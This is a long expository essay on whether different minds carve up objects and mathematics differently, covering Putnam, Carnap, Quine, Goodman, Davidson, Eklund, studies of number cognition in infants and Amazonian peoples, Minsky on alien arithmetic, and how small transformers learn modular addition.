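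Putnam concluded that, in these models, "boson" and "fermion" reflect how we represent the system. Marvan accepts the example but notes that two theories can be mathematically convertible without describing the same part of reality, and he doesn't know how to rule this out here. He also argues that conceptual relativity is compatible with realism, because we choose only how to describe what exists anyway. Putnam came to hold a realist view of this kind in his last years.

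### Carnap's frameworks

Putnam's willingness to accept both counts came from Carnap. Carnap (1950) said in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* that to talk about a new kind of entity, we have to introduce a *linguistic framework*, a set of new expressions with rules for using them. Once we have the framework, we can ask *internal questions* within it. We answer internal questions about things, such as "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?", by looking, and those about numbers, such as "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?", by reasoning from the rules (101 is one).

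Philosophers also ask *external questions*, such as whether numbers or physical things are real at all. Carnap thought that nobody had given these questions a clear meaning. He thought the only sensible question was a practical one, whether to use the framework, and that the answer depends on how simple, efficient and fruitful it is, which are all matters of degree. If talking about physical things is useful, that is a reason to go on doing so, but it isn't evidence that "the thing world" is real.

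Facts can still influence the choice. Physicists normally give an object's position with three numbers. Carnap imagines a confirmed report from a séance that a ball has moved out of a sealed box. It might then be advisable to use four numbers, since a ball could leave a closed box through a fourth dimension, just as you can lift a coin out of a circle drawn on a sheet of paper.

On this view, "How many objects are there?" is an internal question with a definite answer in each framework, and "Which of these objects *really* exist?" is an external one. Quine objected that there is no sharp line between choosing a language and accepting a theory. Physicists accepted atoms partly because atoms made their theories simpler and more fruitful, and Carnap gives the same reasons for adopting a framework. *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird, 2003) reports that most philosophers think Carnap's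 distinction was refuted long ago, largely because of Quine, but argues that the criticisms leave Carnap's main points untouched.

Even if Quine is right, a framework that is efficient for one mind may be clumsy for another. A television presenter says that a storm is heading for Lisbon. A forecasting program may store only the pressure, temperature and wind at each point on a grid, and it can still predict rain there. Neither is mistaken about the weather, although only the presenter treats the storm as an object.

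### Rabbits and rabbit parts

It is also hard to discover which objects someone is talking about. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She translates it as "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean *rabbit stage*, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, or *undetached rabbit part*, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, and you can't point to one without pointing to the others.

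The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" An ear and a foot are different parts of the same rabbit, so a "yes" suggests that "gavagai" means "rabbit", but only if she has correctly translated "is the same as". If the words she used mean "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who is talking about parts will also say yes. She can always keep an unusual translation of "gavagai" by changing her translation of other words.

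Quine concluded, controversially, that there is no fact about which translation is right. Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that we should look at how words combine. If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they don't, the linguist can keep this translation by taking "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but she will need more and more adjustments of this kind, while translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" needs none.

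That seems a good reason to prefer "rabbit", at least when the speakers are human, because they have eyes like the linguist's and they hunt and eat whole rabbits. If the speakers had completely different senses and needs, she would have much less reason to assume that what is simple for her to say is also simple for them.

### Green and grue

The linguist has to work out how somebody else groups things. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman showed that there is a similar problem about how anyone comes to group things in the first place. Let's say a thing is *grue* if somebody examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

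Every emerald that jewellers have examined so far was green. Since they examined them all before 2030, every one was also grue. Suppose that on 2 January 2030 a miner digs up an emerald that nobody has ever seen. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. No emerald has to change colour, because the miner's emerald would have been blue all along. Both hypotheses fit every observation so far, but they make different predictions about the new emerald.

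Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with. Goodman defined *bleen* as "examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". This was Goodman's answer to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date.

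Green and grue do still seem to differ in what it takes to detect them. You can tell that an emerald is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue, you also need to know when somebody first examined it. So a machine can detect green with only a light sensor, but it also needs some kind of record to detect grue. This is a reason to expect most learners to prefer green, but it comes from how learners work and not from the emeralds that people have examined.

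Goodman's own solution was to make predictions with words that people have often used in successful predictions, and he called such words *entrenched*. "Green" is entrenched in our language and "grue" is not. But this wouldn't help us criticise a community that had always used "grue", because its predictions would have been exactly as successful as ours so far.

The problem also arises without strange words or dates. Suppose mushrooms on an island have red or brown caps, white or yellow gills, and a ring on the stem or no ring, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either poisonous or safe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them. If a laboratory tests five kinds, 2³ = 8 of these ways still fit the results. Any untested kind is poisonous in four of the eight and safe in the other four, so the results alone give you no reason to expect one or the other.

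If every red mushroom so far was poisonous, you would still guess that the next red one is too, and leave it alone. But then you are preferring groupings that depend on a single visible feature, which the laboratory didn't tell you to do. These preferences are the inductive biases that Griffiths described. A learner can't get all of them from experience or from a teacher, because it needs some already to generalise from either. In a neural network, they come from the architecture and the training procedure.

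So two learners with the same evidence could group things differently without either overlooking anything. But in Putnam's case, Carnap and the Polish logician expect the same things to happen, whereas people who expect green emeralds and people who expect grue ones can't both be right about what the miner will find. Having the word "grue" is harmless as long as you don't use it to predict the colour of the next emerald.

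### Davidson's argument

Could two minds group things so differently that neither could ever translate the other? Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of this idea. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who speak different languages share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each language into the other. So people with a completely different scheme would need a language that we can't translate.
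2. If we can't translate what they say, we need some other reason to think that it is a language. The usual suggestion is that a language *organises* or *fits* something, either the world or our experience.
3. We can organise only a collection of things. You can organise a wardrobe by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but you wouldn't know what to do if someone asked you to organise only the wardrobe itself. So speakers who organise the world must pick out things in it. If they pick out things that we recognise, we can start to translate.
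4. A theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is simply true. So a different scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
5. We understand truth in another language only through translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and here "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence. So we have no clear idea of what "true but untranslatable" means.

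This is meant to rule out a language we can't translate at all. Davidson then considers languages we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl". (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in the position of the smaller mast.) Either she has mistaken a ketch for a yawl, or she uses the word "yawl" differently from you. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that she uses the word differently.

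You can do this only because you assume that she is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it has two masts. If we know nothing about a speaker's beliefs or the meaning of her words, we have to begin by assuming that most of what she says is true. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. Davidson argues that when some disagreement remains, no rule or evidence can force us to say that the speaker has different concepts rather than different beliefs. So we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. But he doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same.

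We might get around the argument by using an interpreter. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that we would wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly. Perhaps we would at first. But if the Saturnians listened to the Plutonians every morning and then correctly told us where the Plutonians' ships would land, it would be strange to keep doubting that Plutonian was a language.

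### Replies to Davidson

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may extend beyond anything we could ever conceive. Some people can never understand certain human concepts. Someone blind from birth can't fully grasp what colours look like, and an adult whose mind never develops beyond that of a nine-year-old can't understand general relativity. Nagel asks us to imagine a species whose members are all like this adult. One of them might correctly suspect that there are truths none of them could ever understand, but a colleague could use Davidson's argument to "show" that the suspicion makes no sense. There could be minds as far beyond us as we are beyond that species, and then the argument would fail in our case too.

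We could translate everything this species says, but they could translate only part of what we say. Davidson mentions such one-way failures but sets them aside. A defender of Davidson might reply that the species could still translate our remarks about food and the weather, and could tell from these that we have a language. So Nagel's example doesn't show that a completely untranslatable language makes sense. But it does seem to show that a mind could have important concepts that another mind can neither express nor learn, which is enough for an untranslatable difference.

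Putnam objected to a different assumption, that an interpreter has only one language of her own. Suppose she speaks only Carnap's language. Ordinary translators would not accept "There is a red object and there is a black object" as a translation of the Polish logician's sentence about an object that is partly red and partly black, and Carnap's language contains no better translation. On Davidson's view, she would have to conclude that the Polish logician is talking nonsense. But someone who can speak both languages, as most readers of Putnam's example soon can, doesn't need to translate one into the other.

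*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) gives two reasons why Davidson's method might fail with an AI system. First, we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories match its own. For example, a machine might sort pebbles into two bins, always put the same pebble in the same bin, and never explain the difference. Davidson could accept this example, because he allows that one language may have a word that matches nothing in another, as long as we can translate most of the rest. We know that the machine is sorting pebbles, and with enough examples we might learn to sort them as it does.

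Cappelen and Dever consider their second reason more important. An interpreter who uses Davidson's method has to work out what a speaker believes and wants. An AI system might have no desires at all, and only something loosely similar to beliefs, so the interpreter would have nowhere to start. Such a system could still group things consistently and draw conclusions from the groups, and so have concepts in the ordinary sense, even if Davidson might say it has no language to translate. The interpreter's difficulty depends on the system. One of Cappelen and Dever's examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that simply continued a text. A system that pursues a goal over many steps, and changes its plans when something goes wrong, would give an interpreter much more evidence.

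### Are some groupings better than others?

Realists such as David Lewis and Theodore Sider agree that people can group things in endless ways, but deny that all of these ways are equally good. Lewis (1983) argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things that share them really are alike. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the definition of another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. Green would need a long definition, and grue would need an even longer one, because it would include the definitions of both green and blue. Lewis also held that, other things being equal, our words refer to the more natural candidates, so "green" means green and not grue.

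In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider imagines a universe full of liquid, red in one half and blue in the other. A community ignores this boundary, draws a slanting plane across the universe, and has one word for everything on one side and another for everything on the other. These people may never say anything false, but it is hard not to think they are missing something.

Sider applies the same idea to the words "there is". If one meaning of "there is" fits the structure of the world best, that meaning settles whether the particles *a*, *b* and *c* make up three objects or seven. It may be very hard to discover, though. In 2001 Sider argued that any objects have a sum, and in 2013 he argued that nothing has parts at all.

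According to Eli Hirsch, "there is" could have many different meanings, none of them better than the others for describing the world. His view is called *quantifier variance*, because logicians call expressions such as "there is" and "every" quantifiers. Carnap and the Polish logician both speak the truth, Carnap in a language where "there is" covers only the particles and the logician in one where it also covers their sums. If each interpreted the other charitably, as Davidson recommends, they would have nothing left to argue about. Hirsch doesn't think language creates objects, since the particles would be there whatever anyone called them. He also thinks ordinary English has already settled some of these questions, so that in English there are tables but no object made up of your nose and the Eiffel Tower.

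Putnam thought "object" was one concept with different uses, not a word with two meanings. Marvan reports that Putnam compared it to "coffee" in the sentence "There is too much coffee on the table". The sentence might be about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans, but "coffee" has the same meaning in each case.

Having two meanings for "there is" also raises a technical problem, much like the earlier one for "not". Suppose one language contains both meanings, and the Polish logician gives *a* + *b* the name "Sam". From "Sam is partly red and partly black", the usual rule lets us infer that there is something partly red and partly black. If this rule holds for both meanings, then Carnap's "there is" covers sums too, and the two meanings no longer differ. Hirsch can avoid this by saying that "Sam" doesn't count as a name in Carnap's language.

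Hirsch's view seems more plausible for sums than for colours. Counting three objects instead of seven would never cause anyone to be surprised by an event. But groupings that fit the structure of the world may help a learner predict well, and if so, any learner that needs to predict the same things would have a reason to find them, whatever its wiring. Other groupings could still reflect a learner's needs. "Edible" is a useful concept for an animal, but it isn't a natural property in Lewis's sense, and something that never eats might have no use for it.

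### A language without objects

Carnap and the Polish logician disagree about which objects there are, but both describe a world of objects. Matti Eklund asks whether a language could describe the world without referring to objects. *Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund 2024) tells a story, also in the book *Alien Structure*, about an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The inhabitants have successful science and technology, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and no similar devices for naming a thing and describing it. The explorer teaches them a human language. They learn when to say each sentence, but they find it incredible that the sentences could be true, because they can't believe that reality contains objects with properties.

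Eklund thinks such languages are probably possible. Some languages clearly have a kind of structure that others lack. In propositional logic, the simplest modern logic, "All ravens are black" is a single unit, so the notation can't show why it implies that a particular raven is black. Predicate logic can show this. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human languages and human logic already contained every possible kind of structure.

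It is much harder to give a convincing example. In a language with only one type of word, "Socrates Plato" could be a complete sentence. This looks very strange, but the sentence may just mean that Socrates stands in some relation to Plato, in which case it is about two objects after all. Eklund calls this the *disguise objection*. A critic can say that any alien sentence explained in English was an English sentence in disguise, and can doubt that an unexplained one means anything. Eklund doesn't think this counts strongly against alien languages. It may show only that an English speaker can't describe one from the inside, much as Nagel's imaginary species couldn't explain relativity.

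Eklund describes three possibilities if the explorer's story were true. Only one language, ours or the inhabitants', might describe reality correctly, or one might at least describe it better, as Sider would expect. Reality might contain both our kind of structure and theirs. Or it might contain neither kind, so that both languages describe it equally well, which is closer to Hirsch's view.

It would also be difficult to recognise an alien language. In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book, Mahant (2025) notes that a sentence's appearance is a poor guide to the kind of thing it expresses. Eklund argues that a map, which looks nothing like a sentence, may express the same kind of content as one. Beings who produced ordinary English sentences might then be expressing something alien. We couldn't tell from their grammar, so Mahant suggests that we may have to study their conventions and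 cognitive capacities instead.

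## Does mathematics depend on the kind of mind that does it?

An artificial mind might not share even elementary mathematics, which the mathematician Hans Freudenthal chose as the starting point for his language for talking to extraterrestrials. People who disagree about nearly everything else agree about sums, but you can count only what you have already divided into separate things. The inhabitants in Eklund's story, whose language doesn't refer to objects, might therefore never start counting. Much of human arithmetic may also come from the particular brains, hands and languages that people have.

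### Approximate numbers

If you glance at two flocks of birds, you can often tell which is bigger without counting. Psychologists attribute this to an *approximate number sense*, an ability to judge roughly how many things there are. To study it in babies, experimenters repeatedly show them the same number of dots until they lose interest, then change the number. Babies who notice the change look longer. *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) found that babies of this age can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

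Babies can tell 8 dots from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 16 from 24. Whether they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, a pattern known as Weber's law, so a difference of eight dots is enough between 8 and 16 but too small between 16 and 24. Adults can distinguish closer ratios than babies can, but without counting they still find 8 against 16 about as easy as 16 against 32.

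Researchers gave undergraduates and mosquitofish, a small freshwater species, the same number comparisons. The students were more accurate, but *Large Number Discrimination by Mosquitofish* reports that the ratio between the numbers affected both species in a similar way, despite their very different brains.

Some psychologists doubt that these are judgements of number. More dots usually cover more area, and *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?* (2025) notes that no two sets can differ only in number. Experimenters deal with this by varying the other cues. In some trials all the dots are the same size, so the set with more dots covers more area. In others the total area is equal, so the set with more dots has smaller ones. Anyone who relied on area alone would fail the second kind of trial.

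Even if this sense does track number, it falls well short of arithmetic. Every whole number has a next one, but as Izard and colleagues point out, a continuous quantity does not. There is no next length after eight centimetres, for example. A mind with only approximate quantities could tell that 40 is more than 20 but would have no definite idea of 21.

### Exact numbers without number words

About 7,000 people in the Brazilian Amazon speak Mundurukú, which has number words only for one to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues tested 55 of them and ten French speakers for *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004). The Mundurukú used most of their number words loosely. When they saw five dots, they used the word for five only 28 per cent of the time, and they also used it for six, seven, eight or nine dots.

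The Mundurukú did well with large approximate numbers. When asked which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger, even the youngest children were right 70.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In another task, two sets of dots went into a can, and participants compared the total with a third set. The Mundurukú were as precise as the French.

Exact subtraction was much harder for the Mundurukú. An animation removed some dots from a set of up to eight, and participants had to choose whether none, one or two were left. The Mundurukú were almost always right when the set began with fewer than four dots, but only 49.6 per cent of the time when it began with eight, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The size of the set made little difference to the French participants' accuracy. The answer was always small enough for the Mundurukú to name, so their difficulty was in keeping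 track of the larger numbers involved in the subtraction.

The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, seem to have no exact number words. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) tested seven of them on eight tasks, though most of the data came from four men. In the simplest task, Gordon laid out a row of batteries and asked each participant to make a matching row. Participants were fairly accurate with two or three batteries and made more errors with larger numbers. In tasks that also required memory, accuracy fell steeply. Gordon concluded that this was a rare case of strong linguistic determinism, in which people can't entertain a concept because their language lacks words for it.

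In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated Gordon's experiment with fourteen Pirahã adults, using spools of thread and balloons. When the spools stayed in view in a row, participants laid out the right number of balloons in 54 of 56 trials. When the experimenter hid the spools first, they did so in 24 of 56. When the spools were dropped one by one into an opaque cup, nine participants were right in 12 of 36 trials. Gordon's participants may have done worse on the simplest task because they worked on an uneven surface, where his batteries could roll.

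Frank and colleagues also tested *hói*, the supposed Pirahã word for "one". When an experimenter added spools one at a time, speakers used it only for a single spool. But when the experimenter started with ten and took spools away, they used it for as many as six. The word therefore doesn't mean "one", and probably means something like "few".

People with no word for "one" therefore knew that a row with one balloon too many was wrong. They may not have had any idea of the total, because you can match the rows by putting one balloon next to each spool. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for remembering and comparing exact quantities, and don't create the idea of exact quantity. This fits a later finding by Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, that people who have number words also become worse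 at encoding exact quantities when they are using language for another task.

Comparing the Pirahã with Americans makes the effect of language hard to isolate, because the two groups also differ in schooling, trade and much else. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, instead compared thirty Tsimane' adults in Bolivia who varied in how high they could count. In a matching task, participants switched from exact matching to estimation, and none stayed exact beyond the numbers they could count to. Pitt and colleagues concluded that language makes large exact number concepts possible. But people who often deal with exact quantities may both learn more number words and get more practice at matching.

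All these people have the same kind of brain, so the difference between them comes from a learned tool. In the terms used earlier, this is a difference of repertoire. Other species can learn part of the tool. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* reports that trained crows can recognise a numeral and peck or call that many times. None of the studies found people with a different arithmetic. When the Pirahã made mistakes, their answers were scattered around the correct number.

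### Mathematics from the body

The Awetý, also of Brazil, have twenty number words and count on their fingers and toes. Their word for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and their word for twenty means "our feet are complete". *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (2026) reports that twelve speakers could match sets of up to twenty blocks with few errors.

George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that the body shapes even advanced mathematics. In their view, we understand abstract things through *conceptual metaphors*, reasoning about them as we would about familiar, physical things. For example, we understand addition as putting two piles together and a set as a container with its members inside.

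Lakoff and Núñez's most ambitious example is infinity. Ordinary processes, such as walking to a door, end and have a result. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never ends, but according to Lakoff and Núñez we think of it as if it did, and we call its imagined result 0.999… with infinitely many nines. After *n* steps, the gap between the sequence and 1 is 1/10ⁿ. The final result comes after every step, so its gap must be smaller than all of these. The gap must therefore be zero, so 0.999… equals 1.

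Many people may well come to accept the equation this way. But mathematicians can define the result and check it without imagining a completed infinity. The series has the limit 1 if, for any gap you name, however small, its running total eventually gets closer to 1 than that and stays closer.

The metaphor can also mislead. A staircase drawn between opposite corners of a square with one-metre sides is two metres long however many steps it has, because its horizontal parts add up to one metre and its vertical parts to another. As the steps get smaller, the staircase gets as close as you like to the diagonal. If the diagonal were simply the staircase at the end of this process, it would be two metres long, but its length is √2, or about 1.41 metres. Lakoff and Núñez discuss a puzzle of this kind, and they could reply that the metaphor has to be applied carefully. But we know which way of applying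 it is correct only because of the definitions and proofs.

Where an idea comes from also doesn't settle whether it is true. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in dreams, but other mathematicians judged the formulas by trying to prove them. Lakoff and Núñez hold that the only mathematics we can know comes from human minds and brains. This may be right about our ideas, but it doesn't follow that 7 is prime because of anything about us. Long before there were people, seven pebbles could not have formed a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that "seven" and "rectangle" are human concepts, but once we have fixed what we mean by them, only one answer is correct, just as Putnam allowed only one correct count of objects for each use of "object".

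Lakoff and Núñez's account suggests that different bodies could lead to the same arithmetic. Their four metaphors for it are collecting objects, building something from parts, measuring with sticks and moving along a path. You can put three pebbles with four, or take three steps and then four more, and either way you get seven. So a creature that had no hands and never collected anything could still learn to add by moving along a path, for example by swimming.

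### What numbers might be

*Platonists* explain this agreement by saying that numbers exist outside space and time, whether or not anyone thinks about them, so all minds that are right about 7 are right about the same object. This view makes it hard to explain how a brain could know anything about objects that never affect it, a problem the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised in 1973.

*Structuralists* say that mathematics describes patterns, and that a number is only a position in a pattern. In the pattern of the whole numbers, there is a first item, each item has exactly one next item, no item repeats, and every item can be reached by stepping forward from the first. Anything arranged this way can serve as the whole numbers. Benacerraf argued for such a view in 1965 by comparing two standard ways of defining numbers as sets. The number 1 is a member of the number 3 in one but not in the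 other. Both give the same sums, so it seems silly to ask which is right.

If structuralists are right, a mind can represent numbers as marks, finger positions or voltages, as long as these stand in the right relations to one another. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two series that meet the conditions above match each other position by position. But his proof doesn't guarantee that every mind will think of such a series.

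### Would any intelligence find arithmetic?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that intelligent aliens would almost certainly think in ways similar to ours. The first of his two reasons is that every mind has limited time, space and materials. A scene with only fifty features has about a quadrillion combinations of features, so a learner that treated each combination separately would never see the same thing twice. It has to group features into things it can recognise again, and to keep track of the resources it uses.

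Minsky's other reason is *sparseness*. There are few simple procedures, so anyone who searches through them will keep finding the same ones, and anything that resembles a simple idea will be either identical to it or far more complicated. Someone who tries to make a number system like ours but without 4 might say that 2 + 2 is 5. But then 5 has to be even, and they must keep changing the properties of the other numbers until they have only renamed them. Making 139 and 145 the same number would make 6 equal 0 and 4 + 5 equal 3.

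Systems of this last kind can be useful for keeping track of real things, though Minsky thought they couldn't. We use a similar one for the days of the week, where seven days after Monday is Monday again, but it wouldn't work for counting sheep.

Minsky searched through *Turing machines* with the help of a student, Daniel Bobrow, to support the idea of sparseness. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a list of rules. Minsky and Bobrow started with the shortest lists and examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The rest, the only ones that did anything interesting, all kept making a string of symbols longer by one, without end. Minsky took this to be counting, the starting point of arithmetic.

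The result is suggestive, but it is far from arithmetic. A machine with the single rule "if the square is blank, write 1 and move right" will lengthen a row of 1s for ever, much as an icicle grows, but neither can use its length to work out whether there is enough food for everyone. The next steps are short, though, because addition is repeated counting and multiplication is repeated addition.

The result also depends on the search method. Minsky and Bobrow decided which behaviour was interesting, and a different way of writing programs would have put different machines among the first few thousand. Minsky also cites AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that discovered many principles of arithmetic. But Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM had succeeded largely because Lenat wrote its concepts in Lisp, a programming language that suits mathematics unusually well.

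The studies of babies and Amazonian peoples raise a further problem. Minsky thought it unlikely that any brain would find a process similar to but different from counting before it found counting. Yet babies have an approximate sense of number years before they can count, and so do fish, which never learn to count. A process that is simple for a Turing machine may not be simple for a network of noisy nerve cells. Intelligence also does not always lead to counting, since the Pirahã live without it. Minsky could answer that estimation is not an alternative arithmetic, because estimates are right or wrong depending on the exact number, and that a species capable of building spaceships would need to count. This seems right, but it limits the argument to minds with projects like that.

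Minsky called these arguments "very weak" and expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. The arguments make it likely that an alien engineer would know about prime numbers, but give little reason to expect it to know our theory of infinite sets.

### A narrow sample?

The physicist David Wolpert suspects that human mathematics covers only a small part of what there is. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he argues that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed on the savanna. It would be surprising if this happened to be enough to understand all of reality.

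Wolpert then points out that every statement and proof in mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language, which developed for conversation, has the same form. An ant that could think only in pheromone trails might be equally impressed by how well trails describe the world. *Category theory*, a very general branch of mathematics, can describe almost every other branch in terms of objects and arrows between them, but even this may reflect the simplicity of the people who created those branches. Other minds might use infinitely long proofs, or proofs that don't run in a line.

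Mathematicians already study infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert notes that they use finite sentences to do it. He concedes that we can't settle the question with our present abilities.

Another explanation of why our proofs are finite is that a proof has to convince someone, and nobody can finish checking an infinite one step by step. Alan Turing argued similarly in 1936 for a finite alphabet, because among infinitely many symbols some would be too alike to tell apart. These limits apply to any thinker of finite size and speed, including a computer. If this explanation is right, new wiring alone would not free a mind from them, although it might allow much longer proofs.

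Wolpert's suggestion is compatible with most of Minsky's argument. Even if our mathematics is a narrow sample, it may include the simplest part, which other minds would be most likely to find. Being narrow also would not make any of it false.

### Theorems, axioms and interests

If two minds accept the same axioms and rules of inference but disagree about which theorems follow, at least one of them is wrong. Intuitionists reject some classical proofs because they reject some of the classical rules, but they too accept that 17 × 23 is 391.

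A mind has more freedom in its choice of *axioms*. In Euclid's geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with corners at the North Pole and two points on the equator can have three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Someone who lived on a small globe might well start with spherical geometry, but could still agree with Euclid about what follows from Euclid's axioms.

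A mind that shared all our axioms could still add different ones. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if axioms for arithmetic are consistent, and a program can list them, there are statements that they neither prove nor refute. We can add such a statement as a new axiom, but, as Wolpert explains, the stronger system will have undecided statements of its own. Another mind could start from the same axioms and add the statement's negation instead.

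In arithmetic, this freedom is smaller than it looks. Suppose the undecided statement is that every whole number has some property we can check by calculation. If a number lacked the property, a calculation would show it, and the statement would be decided. So every number has the property, and a mind that adopted the opposite axiom would believe in an exception it could never reach by counting. The theory of infinite sets allows more freedom. The *continuum hypothesis* is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither refute nor prove it, and no calculation with whole numbers could decide it. Platonists can still say that one answer is true, but it is hard to see how two minds that disagreed could find out which.

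Architecture probably has the most influence on what a mind finds interesting. Any set of axioms for arithmetic has infinitely many consequences, and most are uninteresting, like 48,271 + 5,906 = 54,177. Wolfram suggests in *A New Kind of Science* that some constructions are common in mathematics because human brains handle them easily. People are familiar with small whole numbers and simple shapes, and they find branching trees fairly easy to follow, but Wolfram suspects that general networks may be fundamentally difficult for them. A machine with a much larger working memory might have other preferences, and proofs by AI systems can now provide evidence about this.

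Even our ten fingers have influenced our mathematics. Children learn that a number is a multiple of 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9, as in 423, where 4 + 2 + 3 is 9. Beings with eight fingers, who counted in eights, would have the same trick for 7 and probably pay more attention to its multiples. They would write 423 differently, but they would agree that it is 9 × 47.

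## Do neural networks add numbers the way people do?

Training pushes neural networks towards correct sums without specifying how to add.

### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the inner workings of a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network's only task was *modular addition*, in which totals wrap round as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. It added numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round to 0 at 113, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

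At first the network memorised the training pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

By then the network was placing the numbers around circles and adding them by rotation. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

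The network doesn't store the angle as a single number. It stores the angle's cosine and sine, which give a point on the circle, and adding two points does not add their angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 270 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150 degrees, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

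The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. With 113 numbers round one circle, neighbours would be only about 3 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998 instead of 1. So the network uses five circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, and only the right answer scores well on all five. On one circle, each number is 14 places on from the last, or about 45 degrees, which makes neighbours easy to tell apart. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 there, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. But on another circle, where the step is 35 places, the same answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99.

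When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from the network's calculations, it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its original performance.

### Clocks and pizzas

A small difference in wiring may change the method a network uses to add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two small transformers that added on a dial of 59 numbers. The transformers differed in their *attention*, the part that controls how strongly one position in the input influences another. One learned its attention in the usual way and seemed to add by rotation, a method Zhong and colleagues called the *clock*. The other had fixed attention and used a different method, which they called the *pizza*.

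The pizza method adds two numbers by finding the midpoint of the straight line between them on a clock face. On a clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 12 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and every other total has its own line. So the network can find which pair of opposite slices contains the result by averaging the two points, without having to multiply.

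This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the totals are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a dial with 59 numbers, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, the network was right 32.8 per cent of the time. With three circles it was right 91.4 per cent of the time, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

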